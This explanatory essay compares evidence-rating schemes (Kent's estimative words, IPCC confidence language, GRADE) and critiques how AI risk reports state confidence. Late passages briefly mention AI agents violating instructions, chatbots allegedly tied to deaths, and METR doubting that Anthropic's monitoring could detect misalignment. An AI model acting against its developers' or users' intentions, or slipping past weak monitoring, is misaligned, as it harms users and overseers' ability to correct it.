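# Evidence ratings and standard confidence terms in AI risk assessments

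## What evidence ratings and confidence terms are for

Evidence ratings and confidence terms are fixed words or grades that experts attach to their conclusions to show readers how far they can rely on each one. They are used in assessments, which are reports where experts judge what a body of research shows for people who have to make decisions. A climate scientist may mark a finding (a single statement in the report) "high confidence" or "very likely", and a medical guideline writer may mark one "low certainty". AI risk assessments use similar terms, but less consistently.

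Standard confidence terms are meant to keep writers and readers from attaching different odds to the same phrase, a problem older than any of the schemes now in use. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls an American intelligence estimate of March 1951, which said that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent sat on the board that oversaw the text. A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and each had a different figure in mind, the lowest about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

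So a group of specialists had worked over a sentence and agreed on it without ever finding out that they disagreed about what it meant. No invasion came in 1951, but that could not show which of them was wrong, because the sentence could mean either a 20% chance or an 80% chance, and both are consistent with no invasion.

"Serious possibility" is a verbal probability, a word or phrase that stands for a probability, and people disagree about how high a probability it means. In a CIA survey of the odds people attach to such phrases, analysts most often put this one at 60% and policy officers at 70%, but only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's figure.

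Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the words. They began with eleven phrases and hung odds on each, then saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. Their second chart started from the numbers and had five steps. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6, and "probable" 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50% and "probably not" 30%, each give or take 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. (Nothing covers the stretch from 12% to 20%, an awkward place for a gap if the event in question is a disaster.)

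A defined vocabulary helps only the readers who share the definitions. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he disparagingly called the "poets", resisted his chart, and one thought he was giving language a bogus precision. Their better argument was that probably as many poets read estimates as write them, and a reader who doesn't know the chart will take "probable" however he usually takes it. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He never got the chart printed in the estimates. Meanwhile, interpreters of aerial photographs had carefully defined their own terms, and their "possible" meant roughly what Kent meant by "probable".

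### Evidence, agreement and likelihood

Readers may want to know about the evidence as well as the odds. Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer who makes three statements about a photograph. The first is that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the officer states as a fact because the camera recorded it. The second is that the airfield is almost certainly military. This is an inference, but a well-supported one, since every aircraft on the field is military. The third is that it is possible the country will lengthen the runway. There is hardly any evidence for this, and perhaps nothing yet to know, because the country's government may not have decided. Kent wanted to keep the word "possible", without modifiers, for important matters like this one, where nobody can responsibly give odds. Used that way, "possible" describes the state of the evidence and leaves the probability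 open.

It helps to distinguish between quality of evidence, agreement and likelihood, which are often confused. Quality of evidence applies to all the studies and data that bear on a finding. It depends on how much evidence there is, how well the researchers did the work, whether the results are consistent, and whether the researchers studied the thing the finding is about. Agreement is how far the lines of evidence, and the experts interpreting them, support the same conclusion. Likelihood is the probability that a stated event or outcome occurs.

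The strength of the evidence, the level of expert agreement and the probability of an outcome can occur in any combination. Experts may agree about something that nobody has tested well, perhaps because they all learned it from the same few papers. They may also continue to disagree despite a large and careful literature, because they interpret it using different theories. And researchers can understand a process thoroughly and conclude from it that an outcome is very improbable.

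Agreement is the easiest of these to overrate. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They warn climate scientists that a group tends to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and then to become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private judgement before the discussion starts, which would have quickly revealed the problem on Kent's board.

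Two coins illustrate the difference between likelihood and the quality of the evidence. Everyone knows that the first coin is fair, so its chance of heads is 50%. The second has an unknown bias and might land heads always, never, or at any rate in between. If every rate is equally plausible, the chance of heads on the next toss is the average over all the rates, which is also 50%. A single bet on one toss is therefore worth the same with either coin.

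If each coin is tossed once and lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to two in three for the unknown one. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the unknown coin's chance of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten heads in a row would raise it to 11/12. Before any tosses, the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the unknown one.

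A bare "50%" leaves out all of this, and much of it matters to a decision-maker. Test tosses of the fair coin would waste money, but even one toss of the unknown coin is informative. A regulator who could commission another study before deciding would want to know which coin the situation resembled. The even spread of plausible rates is also an assumption, and a cautious person might refuse to give any number for the unknown coin. Mastrandrea and colleagues take a similar position, telling authors not to write "about as likely as not", the IPCC's phrase for probabilities between 33% and 66%, when they mean that they don't know.

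*Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC commissioned from the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, questions whether readers need both a likelihood and a confidence level. One can have very high confidence that two fair dice are extremely unlikely to come up as two sixes, but it is simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. The objection is right for dice, because everybody knows how they work, but it fails for the coin of unknown bias. The 2010 guidance note offers a workable compromise: authors should normally give a likelihood only where their confidence is high or very high, and may then leave the confidence unstated. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, the journalism researcher James Painter grants that readers find probabilities easier to grasp than confidence levels, but insists that they need both, above all for improbable events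 with very large effects.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single event shows very little, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. For example, someone who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the tosses. The climate science term "calibrated language" can mislead, because it refers to words with definitions on a common scale, not words that someone has compared with what later happened.

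### Where the two main schemes came from

The IPCC's first guidance paper on uncertainty dates from 2000, when it was preparing its Third Assessment Report (IPCC, 2010). Its stated concern, much like Kent's, was that common terms mean different things in different disciplines and languages. By the Fourth Assessment Report, in 2007, authors had three scales to choose from, and each of the three working groups favoured a different one. The physical science group mostly gave likelihoods. The group on impacts mostly gave levels of confidence, which then had numbers attached, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The group on cutting emissions described only the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement.

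After errors came to light in the 2007 report, including a widely publicised one about the melting of Himalayan glaciers, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for a review. The Council judged the assessment process successful overall and the guidance a good starting point, but it strongly criticised how the impacts group had used the guidance. In the best-known example, the group stated with high confidence that yields from rain-fed agriculture in some African countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020", based on a small number of unpublished studies.

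The words "up to" caused a different problem. The Council pointed out that they arguably make the sentence certain to be true, since a fall of 2% would satisfy it. Many of the group's 71 conclusions about future impacts named no period and no climate scenario. The group also assigned very high confidence to the statement that some future effects of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. The Council said this may well be true, but that nobody should attach a probability to it. Authors will write vaguely if doing so gets them a high rating. The vaguer a sentence is, the less useful its rating is. This seems the most lasting lesson of the episode because it applies to any rating scheme.

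The IPCC was already revising its guidance when the Council released its review. Its drafters had met some weeks earlier, in July 2010, and they finished the new guidance note in November. In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the heads of the working groups list the changes. Confidence was no longer defined by numbers and became a five-level judgement of a finding's validity, based on evidence and agreement. The likelihood scale stayed, with a more explicit instruction to base each likelihood on quantitative analysis. Authors also had to provide a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they reached each key finding. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) still describes the note as the guide IPCC authors use to decide their collective confidence.

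Doctors had plenty of studies and needed to know which ones to trust. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Eccles and colleagues, 2004) traces the effort to grade evidence to a Canadian task force of 1979, which used study design alone. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, counted as good evidence. Studies that compared groups without randomising them counted as fair, and expert opinion as poor. The strength of a recommendation followed directly from the grade. The system was easy to apply but too crude, because a small, badly designed randomised trial still counted as good evidence.

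Rival systems for rating evidence multiplied, and in 2000 the GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) Working Group began as an informal collaboration to address their shortcomings. Twelve of its assessors scored six prominent systems against twelve criteria and agreed poorly with one another. Most of them had helped to develop one of the six, which probably added to the disagreement. The "low reproducibility" of judgements under all six systems, mentioned in the paper's summary, was the assessors' impression. Nobody had two teams grade the same evidence and compare the results, and for most of the systems the assessors were not sure whether judgements were reproducible.

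They did agree that none of the six was adequate, and that the quality of the evidence should be judged separately from the balance of benefits and harms, a principle GRADE kept. A doctor may have good reason to act on weak evidence when the danger is serious and the treatment is mild. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence, meaning how far one can trust an estimate, on four levels from high to very low.

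### The choice for authors of AI risk assessments

International panels, government bodies and AI developers now write assessments of AI risk. The best-known panel assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and publish what they find. Developers assess their own models, usually around the time of release. The readers include ministers and their officials, regulators, outside evaluators, journalists, and the executives who decide whether a model goes on sale. Few of them can rerun the tests, and some of the evidence is confidential, so they depend on the authors' own account of how strong the evidence is. When a developer assesses its own model, those authors work for the company that makes it.

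An author team can write free prose, which leaves room for reasons and exceptions but also allows vague phrases such as "serious possibility", which Kent's board approved. A fixed vocabulary makes findings comparable across chapters and editions, provided that the team defines its terms and applies them to sentences that make a definite claim. An evidence grade suits cases where the main doubt concerns the studies, but knowing that the evidence is poor doesn't tell a reader how worried to be. Numerical estimates are the easiest to check afterwards, but they are also the most likely to make readers think the team knows more than it does. The team can also combine these methods, as the IPCC does, but readers must then keep more than one scale in mind.

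Whatever terms the team chooses, it needs a way to say that it cannot give odds at all, even though readers may press for a number. Kent describes officials who, when told that a figure was impossible to estimate, replied that they would get it from people who knew far less. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It supplied the numbers but printed a warning in red over the tables that nobody should use them without the cautionary text.

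## How AI risk assessments state the strength of their evidence today

The main AI risk assessments describe the strength of their evidence in ordinary prose. They have no list of permitted terms, no grades, and no table that defines "likely" as a range of percentages. Readers have to judge how firm a finding is from its wording, from remarks about missing data a few pages later, and sometimes from a small mark in the reference list. These clues provide a fair amount of information, but they are given unevenly, and the summaries that busy people read omit many of them.

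### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out the following May with contributions from 75 experts. In many cases it did not give confident views, because researchers were still working towards a consensus on the risks.

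This explains why the interim report contains few confident findings, but not why it leaves out how confident its writers were. The IPCC and GRADE scales both include low levels, so a panel whose findings were all tentative could still tell readers which were the most tentative.

The interim report set criteria for including sources. Its writers accepted work that had not been peer reviewed, because AI research moves fast, but they committed to using high-quality sources and listed the signs of one. A good source makes an original contribution, deals accurately with earlier research, answers objections in good faith, describes its methods and admits their limits. It has also been influential, which is an odd criterion because weak papers can be influential too. The criteria only determined whether a source was included, so the reader cannot tell whether a cited source barely met them. The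 criteria also don't cover how large a study was, whether anyone had repeated it, or how far what it measured was from the risks that worry governments.

The interim report stated its findings in phrases such as "relatively well-documented" and "not yet any substantial evidence". On the speed of future progress, its summary reported that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely" and others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. It did not indicate how many experts held each view. The report did include a one-page annex for differing views, and in a closing note Bengio promised to be "more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research are".

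The first full edition came out in January 2025. Its writers added passages on gaps in the evidence and used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. They stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything in the text. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments, and several key findings carry a mark that points to the note. The mark is a kind of evidence rating, since it warns that a finding may already be out of date. Two shorter "key updates" followed in October and November 2025.

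The current edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed. The writers narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where evidence is usually scarcest. Sections on individual risks now share a layout that starts with key information and later covers recent changes, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers.

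The wording of the finding on biological weapons has changed since 2024. In May 2024 the interim summary reported "no strong evidence" that current AI systems could support the development of such weapons. By January 2025 one major company had raised its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium". In February 2026 the summary stated that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

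These statements would lead a reader to conclude that the concern had grown, which is probably right. But the wording alone doesn't show how much the evidence changed, because "there is no strong evidence that it helps" and "we cannot exclude that it helps" may both be true of the same middling evidence. The second statement shifts the burden of proof to those who say it doesn't help. In this case the evidence did change. In the body of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a recent study in which AI systems gave people substantial help on stand-in tasks, compared with internet access alone. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but they give those results less weight because the samples were small, the participants may not have been representative, and the models soon became outdated.

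Bengio promised this in 2024, and other passages do the same. One reports that by late 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) could complete software tasks that take a human expert about half an hour, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of task they could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. It adds that the test tasks leave out much of the mess of real work, such as incomplete information, and may therefore overstate progress, and that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

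The list of key developments at the front of the report reduces all this to a statement that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour tasks. "Reliably" here seems to mean four times out of five, which few people would guess and which the writers themselves consider inadequate for many jobs. Summaries can also omit the level of agreement. The interim summary reported a "broad consensus" that current AI was incapable of causing a loss of control, whereas the 2026 summary states this as fact. Later editions have therefore kept the promise in part. The writers often explain how convincing a particular study is, but they have no regular way to carry that judgement from the study to the finding, or from the body of the report to its summary.

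### What the writers use in place of a scale

In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues divide risks by the kind of evidence behind them. They say there is "robust empirical evidence" for harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other risks, particularly those that may come with future AI systems, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. This division is the closest the report comes to grading evidence. Like the Canadian medical scheme of 1979, it sorts evidence mainly by type, which can be a poor guide to strength. A careful laboratory experiment may support its conclusion much better than a collection of news stories supports an estimate of how common a crime is.

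The evidence described as "robust" also shows only that these harms happen. The section on AI-generated content and crime reports that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited. Incident databases and journalists collect individual cases, and victims may stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. On cyberattacks, the sources that show attackers using AI are rarely enough to conclude with confidence that AI caused a trend. A minister deciding how much money to spend on these problems needs to know how often they happen and how much damage they do, and the evidence on both is poor. A rating for each finding would have forced the writers to separate this weaker evidence from the evidence that the harms occur.

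The 2026 edition relies on the word "plausible" when it discusses the future. It reproduces four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Progress stalls in the first, slows in the second, continues at its recent pace in the third, and accelerates in the fourth until AI systems match or surpass humans at cognitive work. Each scenario includes an explanation of how it could happen and a historical precedent. The precedent for stalling is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots. The precedent for acceleration is DNA sequencing, which improved at a faster than exponential rate for two decades.

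The scenarios are more useful to a planner than a bare statement that the future is uncertain, because a ministry can ask what it would do in each. But they convey very little about likelihood, since together they cover nearly everything that could happen and none has a probability. Calling all four plausible comes close to Kent's unmodified "possible", which left the odds open. The writers may intend this, since they report little expert consensus on which path is most likely. Yet they also write that key trends suggest continued improvement, which sounds as if they consider the faster scenarios more likely, and the reader cannot tell how much more likely.

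Another common phrase is "experts disagree", which the writers usually follow with a description of the positions. On how quickly organisations will adopt AI, for example, some researchers point to its rapid spread in certain sectors, while others argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is. But readers don't learn whether the field is evenly split or a few people dissent from a large majority. It is also often unclear whether the report's own contributors disagree with each other or are only describing disagreement in the literature.

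According to the conclusion, the contributors differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate, but there is "a high degree of convergence" on core findings. This is in effect one agreement rating for the whole document. The core findings are that AI has improved faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown, and that risk management is improving but insufficient. These findings are so broad that agreement on them is to be expected.

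The passages headed "Evidence gaps" are probably the best substitutes for evidence ratings. They describe what nobody has yet measured and sometimes why. For instance, studies of how far AI helps people towards biological weapons are rare, expensive, and legally and ethically constrained. The passages also explain that scores on cyber capability tests may be too high because the model saw the questions during training, or too low because the testers failed to draw out everything it can do. A grade of "low" would include none of this detail and would not help a funding body choose its next study.

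The weakness of these passages is that they describe gaps in the evidence for a whole topic rather than for each finding. The key information is at the top of a section and the gaps are several pages later, so readers must work out which earlier statements each gap undermines. Someone who reads only the key information may miss the gaps entirely. The passages also vary in how definite they are. For biological and chemical risks, the writers conclude that it is unclear whether existing tests underestimate or overestimate the danger. This is candid, but an official can't tell from it whether to treat the risk as higher or lower than the tests suggest.

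The reference list also marks where evidence comes from, which matters because AI companies test their own products. An asterisk beside a reference means that a for-profit AI company published the work, or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. For example, the study that found substantial help on stand-in tasks has an asterisk. The same reference is cited for the tests the AI company Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4, so the strongest result on the subject came from a developer.

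The asterisk marks a paper's ties to AI companies and should not be read as a low grade. It doesn't show how readers should adjust for those ties. A company may be tempted to play down a danger, but it may also like to describe its product as powerful, and its staff often have access that outsiders lack. The rule is also mechanical. A paper with exactly half its authors at AI companies gets no asterisk unless a company published it, and a thorough experiment gets the same asterisk as a promotional document.

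The report's numerical probabilities come mostly from outside forecasts. It draws on work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events. In the median scenario, AI uses 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Experts also gave even odds that AI models would reach certain scores on a hard mathematics test by set dates. In a separate pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting thought a sudden acceleration of AI progress more than twice as likely as skilled generalist forecasters did. These forecasts are among the easiest statements in the report to check later, but they mostly concern AI's capabilities and resource use. The report uses words instead of numbers for the likelihood of harms that might follow.

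The 2026 edition's account of how it was produced doesn't explain why there is no scale. It describes a writing team of more than 30 people, early reviews by subject specialists, and a later round with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. It gives no rule for choosing between "may", "plausible" and "likely". The glossary has no entry for any of those words or for "confidence", though it defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The phrase "high confidence" appears in the text in its everyday sense.

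Two reasons seem possible, but both are guesses. The evidence ages so fast that a rating might be obsolete before anyone acted on it, and rating every finding would give reviewers from 30 countries another point to agree on. The closest thing to a stated reason is the interim report's remark about a missing consensus, but that remark concerns confident views rather than the terms used to express confidence.

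### Ten sentences from the 2026 executive summary

Many officials will read only the executive summary, so the table paraphrases ten of its sentences and sorts what a reader can learn from each about the quality of the evidence, the agreement among experts and the likelihood. The sorting is this reference's own, and Bengio and colleagues might well dispute some of the entries.

| What the sentence states | Evidence | Agreement | Likelihood |
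|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail | "Well-documented" that it happens, limited data on how often | Nothing | It happens already, at an unknown rate |
| AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing | Experiments | Nothing | "Can" |
| People use AI for manipulation, though not yet widely | "Documented" | Nothing | "May increase" |
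| An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | One competition | Nothing | Nothing |
| Attackers may gain more from AI than defenders, or the reverse | "Uncertain", with no reason | Nothing | No odds either way |
| Progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate | Examples of possible causes | Nothing | "Plausible" for every path |
| AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | Nothing | Nothing | "Likely", with no date |
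| New jobs may or may not make up for lost ones | Nothing | Economists disagree, with both positions | Nothing |
| Reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking | "Early evidence suggests" | Nothing | "Can" |
| Risk management will fail to prevent some incidents | A reason: the measures have limits | Nothing | "Likely" |

Only the sentence about economists mentions agreement, which is strange for a document meant to give governments a shared scientific understanding. About half of the sentences give useful information about the evidence, usually its type, but none gives a probability that anyone could later check.

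The summary uses "likely" for two very different forecasts. The first, that AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, is a substantial claim about the economy. The second, that risk management will fail to prevent some incidents, is almost certain to be true, since the same summary describes harms that have already occurred. A reader used to IPCC assessments might take "likely" to mean the same defined probability range in both places. The forecast about incidents is also so vague that hardly anything could prove it false, a fault the InterAcademy Council found in the IPCC's 2007 report.

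"Can" is weaker still. The claim that AI-generated content "can" be as effective as human writing would be true if it matched human writing in one experiment, even if it failed to in ten others. The 77% figure may be the hardest item in the table to use, although it looks the firmest. It comes from one competition, and the summary gives no information about how closely the software used there resembled the systems a hospital or a power company runs.

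Some of these omissions are unavoidable in a three-page summary, which would be unreadable if every sentence were qualified three ways. The body of the report contains much of what is missing. The limited space is a reason to use short labels, which take up less room than qualifying clauses.

### The United Nations panel's preliminary report

A second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now covers many of the same topics. The United Nations General Assembly established it in 2025, and its forty members have a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Bengio is one of its two chairs. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's first report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, and expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

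The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states in a disclaimer at the front that its content represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". The disclaimer covers the whole document, as does the statement in the International AI Safety Report's conclusion, so readers can't tell which points some members would not endorse.

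Sentences from the panel's executive summary, sorted the same way, give a similar picture. The panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which expresses a weak likelihood but does not describe the evidence or the level of agreement. It also writes that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. It attributes this to one study, which shows the reader how narrow the evidence is, and makes the forecast that follows conditional on the trend continuing. In a third sentence, it writes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Hardly any complex technology comes with a scientific guarantee, and "accumulating" gives the direction of the evidence but not the amount.

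The panel also states the same finding more strongly on some pages than on others. The summary says AI assistance "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some research settings, while the body says it "can cut" the work by that amount in some settings. The summary's wording leaves open whether the saving happened, while the body accepts the saving but limits where it applies. Similarly, the summary links AI systems that reinforce users' existing beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". Later pages make clear that, in the court cases, the plaintiffs allege that chatbots contributed to the deaths. The deaths are documented, but "documented" is so close to "linked" that a quick reader will think the cause is documented too.

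Near the end, the panel does something that the International AI Safety Report does only topic by topic. It lists areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They are:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- the shape of the effects on jobs
- the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by groups other than states
- AI's use of energy, water and other resources
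- the full impact of the global supply chain behind AI
- whether governance instruments work in practice
- the effects on culture, human flourishing and autonomy

The list is short, plain and quick for an official to find. It also gives reasons, which differ by area. Productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. For the environment, the reason is that nobody measures and reports effects in a standard way. More funding for measurement would help with the environment much sooner than it would settle the productivity debate.

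As a rating system, the United Nations panel's list has only two levels, listed and unlisted, and the second is undefined. The panel calls the listed topics "example areas", so a topic's absence doesn't mean that the panel is confident about it. For instance, control over highly autonomous AI systems is not on the list, and a reader could take that as a sign of confidence or as an accident of selection.

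The entry on chemical and biological misuse also shows two panels describing nearly the same evidence without a common vocabulary. The United Nations panel states that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying harmful biological agents, although the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence that AI gives people real-world help "mixed" and reported a continuing debate over whether it mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. A government that relies on both reports cannot tell whether the firmer wording comes from new studies, a different drafting group, or the need to say in two lines what the other report said in six pages.

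The contrast on the pace of AI progress is easier to explain. In February, a halt was one of four plausible paths. By July, the panel had several more months of test results to support its statement that improvement had not slowed and was potentially accelerating.

Within a week, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had published a "smoothed" consensus despite its mandate to document disagreement. The five researchers, from the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that showing where they do is the main value of such a panel. They want the panel to present competing positions with the basis for each, and to use "calibrated confidence and uncertainty language" so that readers can see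 how strong the evidence behind each position is.

Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to state how it corrects for its reliance on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on such evidence, even though the panel itself warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems. The International AI Safety Report's asterisks would be a modest start, but the panel's reference list has nothing similar.

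The charge that the panel smooths over disagreement is largely fair, with some exceptions. The panel notes that some experts attribute recent election cases to AI-enabled interference while others contest this, and that economic forecasts diverge. A method is easier to adopt at the start than after several reports have gone out without one, though a new body's preliminary report can be expected to be rough, and the panel has until 2027 to agree on a method.

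Tucker and colleagues don't say which scale the panel should use or who would assign the ratings. They also want the panel to state the strength of evidence behind each position, whereas an IPCC author team rates its own finding. A panel that rated rival positions would have to tell some of its members in public that their side had the weaker evidence. Perhaps for that reason, the first reform they list is a published method that covers how the panel assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. Without one, the panel could attach "high confidence" to text that still smooths over disagreement.

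(Dignum has some connection to the matter. She sat on the United Nations advisory body whose report recommended creating the panel, which the article discloses.)

### Risk levels that developers give their own models

AI developers use fixed levels, but these usually describe a model or a risk rather than the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe several cases from 2025. OpenAI treated two of its systems as "High capability" for biological and chemical risks, a label for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It called this precautionary because it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than its earlier models. Its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would.

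"High" in these cases means roughly that the company could not show the capability was lower. This is a defensible rule for deciding what to do, since a cautious company should probably act before it has proof. But the label is misleading as a description of the evidence. It would also apply to a model that had passed the threshold beyond doubt, so someone who saw only the label might think the company had measured a high capability and was sure of it.

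To call a risk low, a company must have grounds for thinking that the harm won't happen. Finding no evidence of danger supports that rating only to the extent that the search was thorough. In a risk report about its models as of July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Readers can't tell from the word "low" alone how improbable Anthropic thought the harm was or how good its evidence was.

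METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, addressed both points in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

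METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the risk level but disagreed about what supported it. If Anthropic had published a likelihood and a separate rating of the evidence, METR could have accepted the likelihood and disputed the rating, and readers would have seen where they disagreed. Given only the word "low", a minister or an investor could have taken METR's agreement as an endorsement of the whole report.

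How long a rating stays valid also depends on the reason for it. Good evidence that a model is well aligned might still be partly relevant to a more capable successor. If the risk is low mainly because the model cannot yet do enough damage, the rating holds only until the next large gain in capability, and a company would need to reassess the risk after each such gain.

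## Rating the quality of a body of evidence with GRADE

GRADE provides the kind of separate evidence rating that Anthropic's risk report lacked. Medical researchers designed it to rate evidence about treatments, and more than 65 organisations had adopted it by the publication of *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, which compares GRADE with a statistical alternative. People who assess AI risk could use the procedure, but some of its steps suit their evidence poorly, and its record in medicine is mixed.

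### From a question to a grade

Raters first split their question into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. A question might be whether steroids, compared with a placebo, keep infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, out of hospital. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) give detailed advice on this step in the first article of Core GRADE, a condensed version of the method. Guyatt (2025) writes in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that twenty years of separate papers had left users with guidance that was partly out of date and poorly organised.

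Reviewers grade each outcome separately, because the same trials may measure hospital admissions well and side effects badly. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, they should choose the outcomes in advance, in their protocol. They also have to choose the target of the rating, as Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call it in *Core GRADE 2*, because the evidence may make it nearly certain that a drug helps a little but leave it doubtful that the drug helps enough to justify its side effects.

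Raters start evidence from randomised trials at high and evidence from non-randomised studies at low. Non-randomised studies start lower because of confounding, which means that people who chose a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that could explain the result. Raters then look for five problems, and lower the grade by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one.

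- Risk of bias: the researchers designed or ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for instance by losing many more participants from one group than from the other.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: there is so little data that the plausible range includes values that would lead to different decisions.
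- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome or dull results probably stayed unpublished.

Reviewers can also rate evidence up for three reasons, mainly when it comes from non-randomised studies without other serious faults. The effect may be very large, it may grow with the dose, or the likely confounding may work against it, as when sicker patients received the new treatment and still did better. Epistemonikos' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* includes the reverse case, where a study finds no harm even though its biases would have exaggerated harm, which makes its result more trustworthy.

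The process ends in one of four grades, with these meanings in *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review of stroke rehabilitation that uses the standard wording:

- High: the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different.
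- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Taken literally, the lowest grade is a prediction that the estimate is wrong, which is a stronger claim than saying the true value is unknown.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, objected that starting all non-randomised studies at low treats careful comparisons of groups over time the same as crude before-and-after studies. Since 2019, GRADE guidance has let raters start non-randomised studies at high if they assess them with a suitable tool, usually ROBINS-I, which compares each study with the ideal randomised trial it is meant to imitate. Most such studies then lose two levels for confounding and still end up at low, but the rater has to name the flaw, and an unusually good study can avoid the downgrade. Core GRADE still starts all non-randomised studies at low.

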